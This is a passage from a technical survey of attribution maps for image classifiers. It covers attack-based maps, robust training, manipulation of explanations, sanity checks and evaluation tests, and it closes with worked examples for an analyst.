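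They then cut the perturbations along the outline of the object. The part on the object lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, and the part on the background lowered it to between 61% and 69%. The object mattered much more, although it covered less of the image. Perturbing only the background still lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points.

These results show that attacks do act on features people recognize, but not that the rest of a single network's perturbation is noise. Averaging over 270 networks keeps what they have in common and removes what is specific to each, whether that is random variation or a real pattern in how that network classifies images. Such patterns may matter most to an analyst who wants to explain one classifier.

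Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, kept to a single network and averaged over images instead. Their attack looks for one perturbation that makes many different images look like a chosen class to the network:

1. Take a batch of 32 images, made up of one fixed "seed" image and 31 drawn from a random set of 256, and add the current perturbation to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's loss for every image, and combine the gradients, giving the seed half of the weight.
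3. Update the perturbation with a running average of these gradients, and shrink it if its L2 norm exceeds 10.
4. At intervals of 50 iterations, feed the perturbation alone into the network's convolutional layers, keep and amplify the regions that produce strong activations, and erase the rest.

After 300 iterations, the perturbations for ordinary versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 contained recognizable parts of the target class, such as the segments and legs of a centipede. Earlier work had found such features only in perturbations of robust models, and some researchers had concluded that ordinary networks process images in a way that has little to do with human perception. Jalwana and colleagues argue that the evidence for this conclusion was weak, because a perturbation for one image reflects the peculiarities of that image and reveals little about the classifier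 in general.

Optimizing a perturbation over many images is not enough to make it look like an object. Akhtar points out that universal perturbations, which fool a network on most images without aiming for a particular class, have regular patterns but do not look like objects. A common target class therefore seems necessary too. The fourth step probably also helps, since it deliberately removes weak, spread-out changes. The evidence that the results are recognizable is mainly pictures.

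The finding shows that an ordinary network has learned visible features of a centipede, so a scattered attribution map does not prove otherwise. But the finding is of limited use for attribution, because the method removes the dependence on any one image, and an attribution map is supposed to explain the prediction for one image.

### A penalty on changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues stay with one network and one image. To the objective of their plain L2 attack they add a penalty on how far the perturbation moves the network's internal activations:

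(M(x + δ) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖h_l(x + δ) − h_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where T is the target margin, as before, h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. For most of their ImageNet tests, they set T to −2, λ′ to 10,000 and λ to 1. A perturbation that grows rapidly from layer to layer now has a high penalty, so the optimizer has to find another way to change the prediction. The extra term needs little additional computation, because the network computes these activations anyway.

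In a sample photograph, the changes became more compact and more concentrated on the object as the penalty covered more layers, but they were still too small for people to see in the altered image. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both proposed explanations are partly right. Limiting the growth through the layers removes much of the scatter, but many small changes can still add up to a different prediction.

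The next table compares the methods on two tests of location. Localization error is the share of 2,000 ImageNet photographs in which a box drawn around the map's main region fails to match the hand-drawn box. The pointing game uses photographs from the VOC dataset, and its difficult subset contains small objects with a distracting object nearby. The guided variant multiplies the perturbation by the input gradient. Extremal perturbation is a later version of the optimized masks described above.

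| Method | Localization error (lower is better) | Pointing game, all | Pointing game, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 attack | 0.46 | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalized attack | 0.43 | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Penalized attack, guided | 0.41 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| RISE | 0.48 | 86.7% | 75.4% |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.52 | 88.0% | 77.3% |
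| Plain gradient | – | 76.3% | 56.9% |

After heavy blurring, with a standard deviation of up to 30 pixels, the plain L2 attack's scattered changes located the object slightly more often than Grad-CAM did. The changes must therefore be denser on the object than elsewhere, even when the raw map looks like noise. The penalty improves localization by only three points.

Tuning may account for some of that lead. Elliott and colleagues chose the layers by trying different sets on the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test images, but ran the competing methods with the settings provided. On those 1,000 images, the error ranged widely with the choice of layers, from 0.425 for the best set to 0.574 when the penalty covered only the last layer tested. In the pointing game, the penalized attack clearly beat the plain one but did worse than Grad-CAM and RISE, especially on difficult images.

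For the deletion and insertion tests, the amount of blur makes a large difference:

| Map | Blur (standard deviation) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 attack | none | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Plain L2 attack | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Penalized attack | none | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Penalized attack | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Penalized attack | 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
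| Penalized attack | 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | – | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | – | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Image minus its blurred copy | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Blurring the map improves its insertion score but worsens its deletion score. Greying out a few scattered pixels is enough to disrupt a classifier's prediction, but the classifier needs connected patches to recognize an object. The penalized attack has the best deletion score in the comparison, 0.07, but only without blur, when its insertion score is a mediocre 0.54.

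The map in the last row is the difference between the photograph and a blurred copy, so it marks edges and texture without using a classifier. Its insertion score of 0.59 still beats those of the plain gradient and the plain L2 attack. A good insertion score can therefore come partly from marking the detailed parts of a picture, which often belong to the object.

The penalty also changes what the map measures. A plain attack shows where the prediction is easiest to change, while a penalized attack shows where it can change with little disturbance to the intermediate layers. The penalty can therefore hide a fragile background pattern that the classifier relies on. The penalized map is a reasonable choice for showing which object features affect the prediction, but the plain map is safer for checking whether anything else does.

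### What robust training changes

Training a classifier on adversarial images usually makes its maps cleaner, and the formula for the best small attack partly explains why. The best small L-infinity attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε Σ|g_i|, so training against such attacks pushes the network toward gradients with a small L1 norm. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7. L-infinity training therefore penalizes the first gradient less, because it is concentrated on one value. L2 training penalizes both equally, because an L2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₂.

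Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. As the training set and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks, training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible error. If several classifiers have that error, training selects one that minimizes the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training rather than the usual procedure and does not extend to deep networks.

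Their experiments do use deep networks, and the results agree with the theory. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, L-infinity training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradients and made more of their entries nearly zero. On CIFAR10, even a small training budget that hardly affected accuracy had this effect. L2 training did not increase sparsity by the measure they used.

However, sparsity cannot fully explain the cleaner maps. The robust networks in the two-block experiment of Shah and colleagues had trained against L2 attacks, and their gradients still ignored the empty block. A map can also be sparse and mark the wrong few pixels. The gradients of robust networks also vary less from place to place, as the comparison of gradients at the image and at the class boundary showed. *SAM* (2020) reports that adding random noise to an image changed the gradient maps of robust classifiers much less than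 those of ordinary ones on all three similarity measures used.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, L-infinity adversarial training, and adversarial training of a network with an extra smoothing block. The smoothing block blurs the activations after the first convolutional or residual block, recombines the channels and adds the result back to the unblurred activations. This damps rapid variations that would otherwise reach the input gradient.

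The table shows their results for plain gradient maps. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Output-side instability compares the relative change in the map with the change in the logits when the image changes slightly.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
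|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but increased their output-side instability. Smoothing reversed most of that increase on ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR10. The increase may be less worrying than it sounds, because a robust model's logits move less when the image changes, so the ratio of map change to logit change can rise even if the map is steadier. In direct comparisons of maps before and after adding noise, the adversarially trained models were more stable than the ordinary ones, and smoothing improved them further.

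Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. When asked which map was most comprehensible, 58% chose the smoothed model's, 27% the adversarially trained model's and 15% the ordinary model's. The clean maps also made the students trust the smoothed model's classification more. They rated their trust at 3.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.02 for the ordinary model, even though the ordinary model was about ten percentage points more accurate on the two datasets in the study.

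A robust model's map explains the robust model, not the original. Adversarial training changes the weights and may remove the dependence the analyst is looking for, such as reliance on a faint watermark. The accuracies on ImageNette imply that the ordinary and adversarially trained models gave different predictions for at least a quarter of the test images. Even when both models predict "sheep", they may rely on different features. Someone who wants the cleaner maps has to use the robust model for the predictions too, and accept its lower accuracy.

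### When the map changes but the prediction does not

An importance map can change completely between two images that look the same and get the same prediction. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has value 0.50 and gradient (1, 0) at (0.50, 0.49), so all the importance goes to x₁. At (0.49, 0.50) the value is still 0.50, but the gradient is (0, 1) and all the importance goes to x₂. Both gradients are correct, because the function switches from one input to the other where they are equal.

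A ReLU network has a huge number of points where a unit switches on or off. The network's output is continuous across these points, but its gradient jumps. Sarpong and Commey describe how attackers exploit this by searching for a tiny change to the image that shifts the importance map but barely affects the prediction.

Early versions of this attack needed the network's weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) carried it out in *EXIAA* using only the network's predictions and explanations. For a photograph of a dog whose second most likely class is "cat", they take a picture the classifier confidently labels "cat", compute its attribution map and select the values of the highest-scoring pixels. They then blend those values into the dog photograph at a strength of 3% to 15%. At 3%, a value of 0.2 in the dog photograph and 0.8 in the cat picture becomes 0.218.

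The tests used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with gradient maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. At the same blending strength, the perturbation changed the maps considerably more than random noise did, particularly for the transformer. But the measure of change adds up the differences between two maps pixel by pixel, so two noisy maps can differ greatly even when a viewer would point to the same part of the picture in both.

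Pesce and colleagues did not test perturbation maps. An L2 attack with a very small budget reproduces the gradient, so its map should be as easy to manipulate as a gradient map. A larger budget takes the attack through several linear regions, which may average out some of the jumps in the gradient, but the search can also end at a different point. The Greedy-AS maps described earlier were less stable than gradient maps under small changes to the image, so using attacks does not guarantee stability.

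### Checks on a scattered map

The simplest check is to repeat the attack from several small random starting points and compare the maps. One useful measure is the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in each pair of maps, which would be about 10% by chance. Mądry and colleagues' runs reached similar losses through very different perturbations, so similar final margins are not enough to show that the maps agree. Each map also retains some of its random start, so the average over several starts is better than any single map.

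The analyst can also attack slightly noisy copies of the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* averages the results over about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. For a ten-step attack, 50 copies take as much computation as 1,500 forward passes. The average describes a neighbourhood of the image rather than the image itself. The noise must be weak enough that the prediction stays the same. If a mark disappears at the lowest noise level, the analyst should not rely on its exact location.

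Running the attack at half and at double the budget shows whether the map depends on an arbitrary stopping point. A mark that appears only at the largest budget may belong to the class the attack is moving towards. Running a second attack, such as DeepFool after PGD, shows whether the map depends on the optimizer. Before interpreting a difference between the maps, the analyst should check that both attacks lower the same output and end at the same class, and that the difference remains after more steps. Sarpong and Commey recommend similar precautions when any two attribution methods disagree.

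For scatter in the background, a more direct check follows the experiment of Menn and colleagues. The analyst applies the background and object parts of the perturbation separately and records how far each lowers the margin. Suppose the full perturbation lowers it by 1, the object part alone by 0.7 and the background part alone by 0.3. The background changes then affect this classifier, even if they look meaningless. If the background part alone does almost nothing, it may still matter in combination with the object part. A masked attack on the background can test whether other changes there would lower the margin more.

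A background effect that survives these checks could be a learned association, such as grass with sheep, or a response to faint evidence for another class. To tell them apart, the analyst can replace the grass with another plain surface in several photographs. If the sheep logit falls each time, the classifier probably uses the grass as evidence. If the logit hardly changes, the attack was more likely adding new evidence.

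## Testing the maps and choosing between attribution methods

A map can pass every stability check without depending on the classifier. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, draws the same outline around a sheep every time, and the outline looks like a reasonable explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some widely used attribution methods gave maps very similar to an edge detector's. They proposed a way to test whether a method uses anything the network has learned.

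### Randomizing the weights

The parameter randomization test replaces the network's weights with random ones and computes the map again. In the cascading version, the researcher randomizes the last layer, then the last two, and so on back to the first, and compares each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes once the learned weights are gone, it cannot explain what the network learned. A related test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

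Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients fell in between. A bird remained recognizable in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization dropped to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

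*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) accepts that a map should depend on the weights, but objects to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, depends on how the scores in matching patches vary together. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so a method that outputs noise gets an almost perfect result.

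A faithful map should also keep part of its pattern when later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so the lake should get a low score whether the later weights are learned or random. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the old ones.

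The result of a weight randomization test also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even an untrained network's map may mark it. On tasks where the network had to use one object and ignore another, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before. Weight randomization is therefore useful for catching a method that ignores the network, but a map that changes more when the weights are randomized is not necessarily a better map.

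For an attack-based map, the analyst should lower the same class's logit in the trained and randomized networks, because the randomized one will usually predict a different class. If the method uses random starting points, two maps of the same trained network will also differ, so the analyst should measure that difference too. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons for SEAMS, a method that optimizes a mask. Masks from a trained and a fully randomized network had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with about 0.84 for masks from repeated runs on the same trained network. The drop is much larger than the method's own randomness can explain.

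Networks that calculate differently can also produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which importance passes back through the layers, instead of the final maps. It reports that this comparison separated trained networks from randomized ones even where their maps looked alike.

### Unfamiliar images in removal tests

A map that depends on the weights may still mark the wrong pixels. Deletion and insertion tests check how the map ranks pixels, but they feed the classifier images with holes, patches and blurs that it never saw in training. In their review of gradient methods, Wang and colleagues note that when the score falls, it is hard to tell whether the missing evidence or the damage from removing it is responsible. Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of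 XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite a digit classifier that was 91% confident about an image of random noise.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet50's internal features to measure how far the altered images in insertion and deletion tests were from ordinary ones. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still within it. Insertion rankings of methods were fairly stable across 11 ways of replacing pixels, but this stability may be a poor sign of reliability. Every insertion run starts from an image far outside the normal range, so the map that makes the image look normal soonest gets the best score.

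Deletion rankings of attribution methods changed greatly with how the pixels were replaced, and Picard and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Replacing pixel i with zero changes the output by g_i x_i, its gradient times its value, so the best deletion order ranks pixels by that product. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output in proportion to g_i alone, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

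Several remedies keep the altered images closer to normal or give less weight to the strange ones. ROAD fills in removed pixels using their neighbours. Qiu and colleagues multiply each prediction by an estimate of how normal the altered image is, from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original. They apply this correction to the tests and to RISE, occlusion and LIME, because those methods build their maps from the same kind of images. Picard and colleagues optimize a replacement image that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer.

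Another approach, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new network on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it. The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image before training, then compares the network's accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images, but each proportion of pixels removed requires a full training run. The test also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

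### Undoing an adversarial perturbation

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid removing pixels at all. They make a change to the image that is almost invisible but lowers the classifier's confidence, then reverse it pixel by pixel:

1. Run FGSM with the smallest step an 8-bit image allows, so that every pixel value goes up or down by 1/255.
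2. Skip the image if the attack has not changed the prediction.
3. Restore the original values of the highest-scoring pixels on the map, then the next highest, until the whole image is back to normal.
4. Record the probability of the original class after each restoration, and compute the area under the curve. A higher area is better.

The four-pixel example shows how the order of restoring pixels affects the score. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of (4, −2, 2, 1), a sign step of 0.12 lowers the margin to −0.08. If a map ranks the pixels A, B, C, D, restoring them one at a time in that order gives margins of 0.40, 0.64, 0.88 and 1.00. A map with the reverse ranking gives 0.04, 0.28, 0.52 and 1.00. Including the starting value, the average margin is 0.57 for the first map and 0.35 for the second.

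Nieradzik and colleagues reject an L2 attack for this test because it changes pixels by unequal and fractional amounts. The same property makes the L2 norm well suited to making a map. If the attack had already changed A more than the others, restoring A would recover 64% of the lost margin instead of 44%, and the test would favour the gradient's ranking even more strongly. Changing the pixels equally at least means that only the map ranks them.

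They compared their test with three removal tests on ImageNet, a set of pet photographs and a set of chest X-rays, using five convolutional networks for each. Each of the 15 pairs of dataset and network gave a ranking of 14 attribution methods and two controls, an edge detector and a random map. A sound test should put the random map last and the edge detector just above it. In the table, "steps in the right direction" is the share of steps at which the probability moved as expected or stayed the same. "Agreement" is the average Kendall correlation between the 15 rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

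| Test | Steps in the right direction | Roughness of the curve | Edge detector second to last | Random map last | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 65% | 1.71 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.24 |
| Insertion, black start | 67% | 1.66 | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.35 |
| Insertion, blurred start | 65% | 1.24 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.43 |
| Undoing the perturbation | 97% | 0.89 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.47 |

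The two controls are the best evidence for the new test. Averaged over all combinations, the deletion test gave a random map a slightly better score than Grad-CAM, which is hard to defend. The new test's advantage in agreement is small, at 0.47 against 0.43 for blurred insertion, and both figures vary widely between pairs of rankings.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence than they look. If the network is almost linear over such a small step, restoring any pixel raises the output, because FGSM moved every pixel in the direction that lowers it. The curve would then rise steadily even for a random map. Nieradzik and colleagues found more fluctuation with larger steps, which fits this explanation.

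They also argue that the altered images stay close to the training data, since the alteration changes an image's histogram about as little as brightening the image by one level. That is true of the pixel values taken separately, but random noise or ordinary brightness changes would almost never produce the same pattern of increases and decreases, and this pattern causes the classifier's wrong answer. The test avoids the obvious artefacts of black patches, but its images are still not normal in every respect.

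### The ranking and its explanation

SmoothGrad had the highest average score on all three datasets, and the plain gradient came second each time. The next table shows average scores over all 15 combinations for some of the methods. Grad-CAM++ and Recipro-CAM are variants of class activation mapping.

| Method | Undoing the perturbation (higher is better) | Insertion, blurred start (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
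|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.321 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random map | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

The plain gradient is second in the first column, but its blurred insertion score is the lowest of all 14 methods. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map available, but the test may support only a narrower conclusion. To first order, restoring pixel i raises the output by |g_i|/255, so it is best to restore pixels in order of absolute gradient. The plain gradient map is therefore close to the best order by construction, and SmoothGrad is an average of such maps.

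Their experiment with SmoothGrad's noise level has the same limitation. Of the four levels, 0.01, the lowest, scored best on their test and gave the cleanest picture, while 0.5, the highest, scored best on the deletion test but produced grid-like artefacts. This counts against the deletion test. But the lowest noise level also keeps SmoothGrad closest to the plain gradient, so the result does not show that the new test identifies good maps in general.

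Switching from FGSM to PGD raised the attack's success rate on chest X-rays from 95.8% to 100% but didn't change the ranking of methods, so the test depends little on the strength of the attack. It still measures local sensitivity, and an L2 attack with a small budget should do about as well as the plain gradient, because both rank the pixels in the same order.

### Attacking the top 5% of pixels

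Trędowicz and colleagues compared maps with a masked attack, running PGD on only the 5% of pixels that each method scored highest. They used 100 ImageNet images and two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between the patches.

SEAMS looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the network's output. It fills the rest with a mixture of a heavily distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same image. DAVE and LeGrad, two of the competing methods, are designed for vision transformers.

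| Method | Attacks that succeed at 8/255, ViT-B/16 | Attacks that succeed at 8/255, DeiT-III-B/16 | Smallest successful budget, ViT-B/16 | Smallest successful budget, DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Gradient × input | 97.5% | 61.2% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
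| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% | 2/255 | 4/255 |

Trędowicz and colleagues count SEAMS's resistance to attack as a merit, because they want evidence that is enough to sustain the prediction and regard it as more stable if small changes cannot easily overturn it. Hsieh and colleagues would read the same table the opposite way. In their test, a low norm inside the region is a sign that the prediction depends on it, so integrated gradients would do best on both networks and SEAMS would do badly. The original table contains both readings, because the arrows in its headings mark low budgets and high success rates as better, while its caption states the opposite.

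The attack alone does not establish either reading. For example, five per cent of the pixels in an empty sky would probably resist attack very well, but they would not be enough for a classifier to label the image "sheep". Trędowicz and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly selected pixels.

Duplicate evidence may explain part of the resistance. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few, because those suffice, while sensitivity-based methods mark them all. The prediction may stay the same after an attack confined to one strawberry because the others are intact. This would show that the marked strawberry is not necessary, though it could still be sufficient. The outside norm of the selected pixels would test sufficiency more directly.

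The differences are also small. The reported percentages aren't whole numbers, so they can't be out of 100 images. They match totals of 81 images for ViT-B/16 and 85 for DeiT-III-B/16, probably the ones each network classified correctly. On those totals, SEAMS beat LeGrad by only four images on ViT-B/16, 69 successful attacks against 73, and tied with SmoothGrad at 48 on DeiT-III-B/16.

Another experiment by the same group provides stronger support for SEAMS. They kept only the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest with ROAD and recorded the probability of the original class. On ViT-B/16, the average probability was 74% for SEAMS, 51% for integrated gradients and 14% for SmoothGrad. SEAMS optimizes for a similar goal, but with a different fill, so the test is at least partly independent.

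SmoothGrad came last in that experiment but first in the ranking by Nieradzik and colleagues. One reason is that the experiment measured sufficiency, while the ranking measured sensitivity. The two studies also used different networks. When Trędowicz and colleagues ran a deletion test on a convolutional classifier of retinal photographs, SmoothGrad came second to SEAMS, but the difference was not statistically significant.

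*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on a larger scale. It compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, and rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. An analyst should therefore look for test results on the type of network being explained, or rerun the tests on it.

### Tests that favour similar methods

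A method can score well on a test because both rely on the same operation. Greedy-AS, for instance, selects pixels with masked attacks and does best when the selection is evaluated with masked attacks. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, so those scores are not independent evidence for its maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimizes the insertion score directly, but then examines the hidden computation that produces it. It argues that a high score shows only that the chosen pixels raise the probability along one particular sequence of altered images.

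A test that uses the same method as the map can also miss the same errors. On the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an attack gives x no importance, and a test that attacks x again appears to confirm this. An attack-based test can still catch mistakes in an attack-based map, since a map that fails it probably has a fault, but passing it is little evidence that the map is correct.

Testing maps against bounding boxes avoids this problem but favors maps that match people's expectations. Nieradzik and colleagues criticize the use of object outlines for the same reason, and add that a classifier may need only one part of an object. Sarpong and Commey describe the mistake as confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

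Boxes can also be too easy to hit. If a box covers 70% of the image, a random point lands inside it 70% of the time. In the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, class activation methods had the best box scores on convolutional networks and most transformers. Scoring the maps against exact object outlines showed that most of this lead arose because the box test had reached its ceiling.

### Planting a cue

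The best way to avoid both problems is to build a test where the right answer is known. Yona and Greenfeld placed two small ImageNet pictures together in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes, including espresso, and the pictures were positioned at random. After training, a ResNet18 classified about 77% of the images correctly, which it could do only by using the relevant picture. Its gradient and guided backpropagation maps marked the espresso, while those of networks without this training marked both pictures.

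An analyst can plant a smaller cue in a similar way:

1. Add a small coloured square to every training image of sheep, at varying positions, and to no other images. Train the classifier on them.
2. Check that the classifier uses the square. Adding it to a photograph of a cow should change the prediction to "sheep", and removing it from a photograph of a sheep should change the prediction to something else.
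3. Compute maps for images in which the square decides the prediction, and count how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie inside it.
4. Compute maps of the same images for a classifier trained without the square, as a control.

A square of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 image. If 60% of the top 400 pixels fall inside it, the map clearly locates the cue. The control shows whether the method marks bright squares regardless of the classifier.

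The second step is essential because a poor result could otherwise just mean that the classifier never learned to use the square. Sarpong and Commey describe the same check in an earlier protocol for text classifiers, which planted particular words in the training data. The analyst must also decide how to score marks on the map where the square is absent but could have appeared, like those in Shah and colleagues' two-block images. These marks are clearly errors only if the map is meant to show contribution.

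A method that finds a planted square may still miss a subtler cue, such as the texture of a fleece, and it may fail on the classifier in use even if it works on the specially trained one. Planting several kinds of cue helps, as does adding a test that uses no gradients, such as replacing regions with content from other photographs.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that, to pass a test, an attribution map should have to beat the best trivial control, not just a random map. That control can often be an edge map, or a plain spot in the middle of the image, since photographers tend to centre their subjects.

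### Comparing the methods

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference image, path and kind of perturbation. The choice of method therefore depends first on the question the analyst wants to answer.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Resolution | Main choice | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
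| Attack-based map | Which small changes lower the margin most? | Gradients | Pixels | Norm, budget and stopping rule | Scattered marks, or marks where evidence for another class is easy to add |
| Plain gradient | How fast does the output change with each pixel? | Gradients | Pixels | Which output to explain | Noise, and zero scores where the output is flat |
| SmoothGrad | How fast does it change on average near this image? | Gradients | Pixels | Noise level | Artefacts when the noise is too strong |
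| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel add relative to a baseline? | Gradients | Pixels | Baseline | Zero scores for pixels that match the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas of a late layer support the class? | Activations and gradients of that layer | Coarse, often 7 by 7 | Layer | Imprecise location, and poor results on some transformers |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when a patch is covered? | Class scores | Patches | Patch size and fill | Misses evidence that appears twice |
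| RISE | How high is the score on average when a pixel is visible? | Class scores | Blurred regions | Number and size of masks | Sampling noise, and unreliable scores on masked images |
| LIME | Which segments best predict the score in a local linear model? | Class scores | Segments | Segments and weighting of samples | The map changes with the segments or the samples |
| SHAP | What does each feature add on average over all orders? | Class scores; some versions use gradients | Usually segments | What replaces a missing feature | Sampling error, and unrealistic combinations of features |
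| Optimized masks | Which small region destroys or preserves the prediction? | Gradients | Pixels or smooth regions | Size penalty and fill | Finds only one of several sufficient regions |

### A suspected background cue

Suppose a team has the weights of a network that distinguishes wolves from huskies and suspects that the network relies on snow. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier classifier that did this. Grad-CAM is too coarse to separate the snow from the fur along the animal's outline, and a method chosen for its bounding-box score might hide the problem. An attack-based map suits this case, with the L2 norm and a loss equal to the wolf logit minus the husky logit.

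The first gradient of each attack can be used to screen a few hundred photographs quickly. If the background covers 60% of the pixels but contains 80% of the squared gradient, it is worth examining further. A ten-step attack then shows which parts of the background it changes. These changes show that the classifier is sensitive to those pixels, but not that it relied on the snow in the original photograph, because the attack may be drawing faint traces of a husky there.

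To test whether a classifier relies on the background, the team can replace the background and leave the animal unchanged. Cutting out the animal leaves unnatural edges, so the team also needs a control replacement with similar edges. Suppose that replacing the snow behind wolves with snow from another photograph lowers the average margin by 0.3, while replacing it with grass lowers it by 2.5. The edges are similar in both cases, so about 2.2 of the second drop comes from changing snow to grass. The team can then put snow behind huskies and see whether the predictions move towards "wolf". If these replacements change the predictions but the map assigns the snow little importance, the team should trust the replacements over the map.

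### A model without gradient access

Suppose the classifier is an online service that returns class scores and allows 1,000 queries for an image. An attack-based map would need far too many queries, as would RISE with its usual 6,000 masks. Occlusion is the natural place to start. Covering each of the 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels with two different fills takes 98 queries, plus one for the original image. If a patch matters with both fills, its score is probably not due to the replacement colour.

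If one area stands out, smaller patches can map it in more detail. A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 121 positions in a 96-by-96-pixel area, which means 242 queries with two fills. The map will still be coarser than a gradient map, but each score comes from the service's actual output for an altered image.

If covering one patch at a time has little effect, the image may contain the same evidence twice, as in the photograph with two sheep. LIME can detect this because it covers many patches at once. With the same 49 squares as segments, 600 random combinations give about 12 samples for each weight in the linear model. Fitting the linear model separately to each half of the samples shows whether the highest weights are stable or mostly sampling noise.

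The analyst cannot randomize the service's weights, so the final check has to use its outputs. The analyst can cover the region with the highest attribution, using a fill not used to make the map, and then do the same to 20 other regions of the same size and shape. This takes 21 queries. If covering several of the other regions lowers the classifier's score just as much, the map has not marked an unusually important region.
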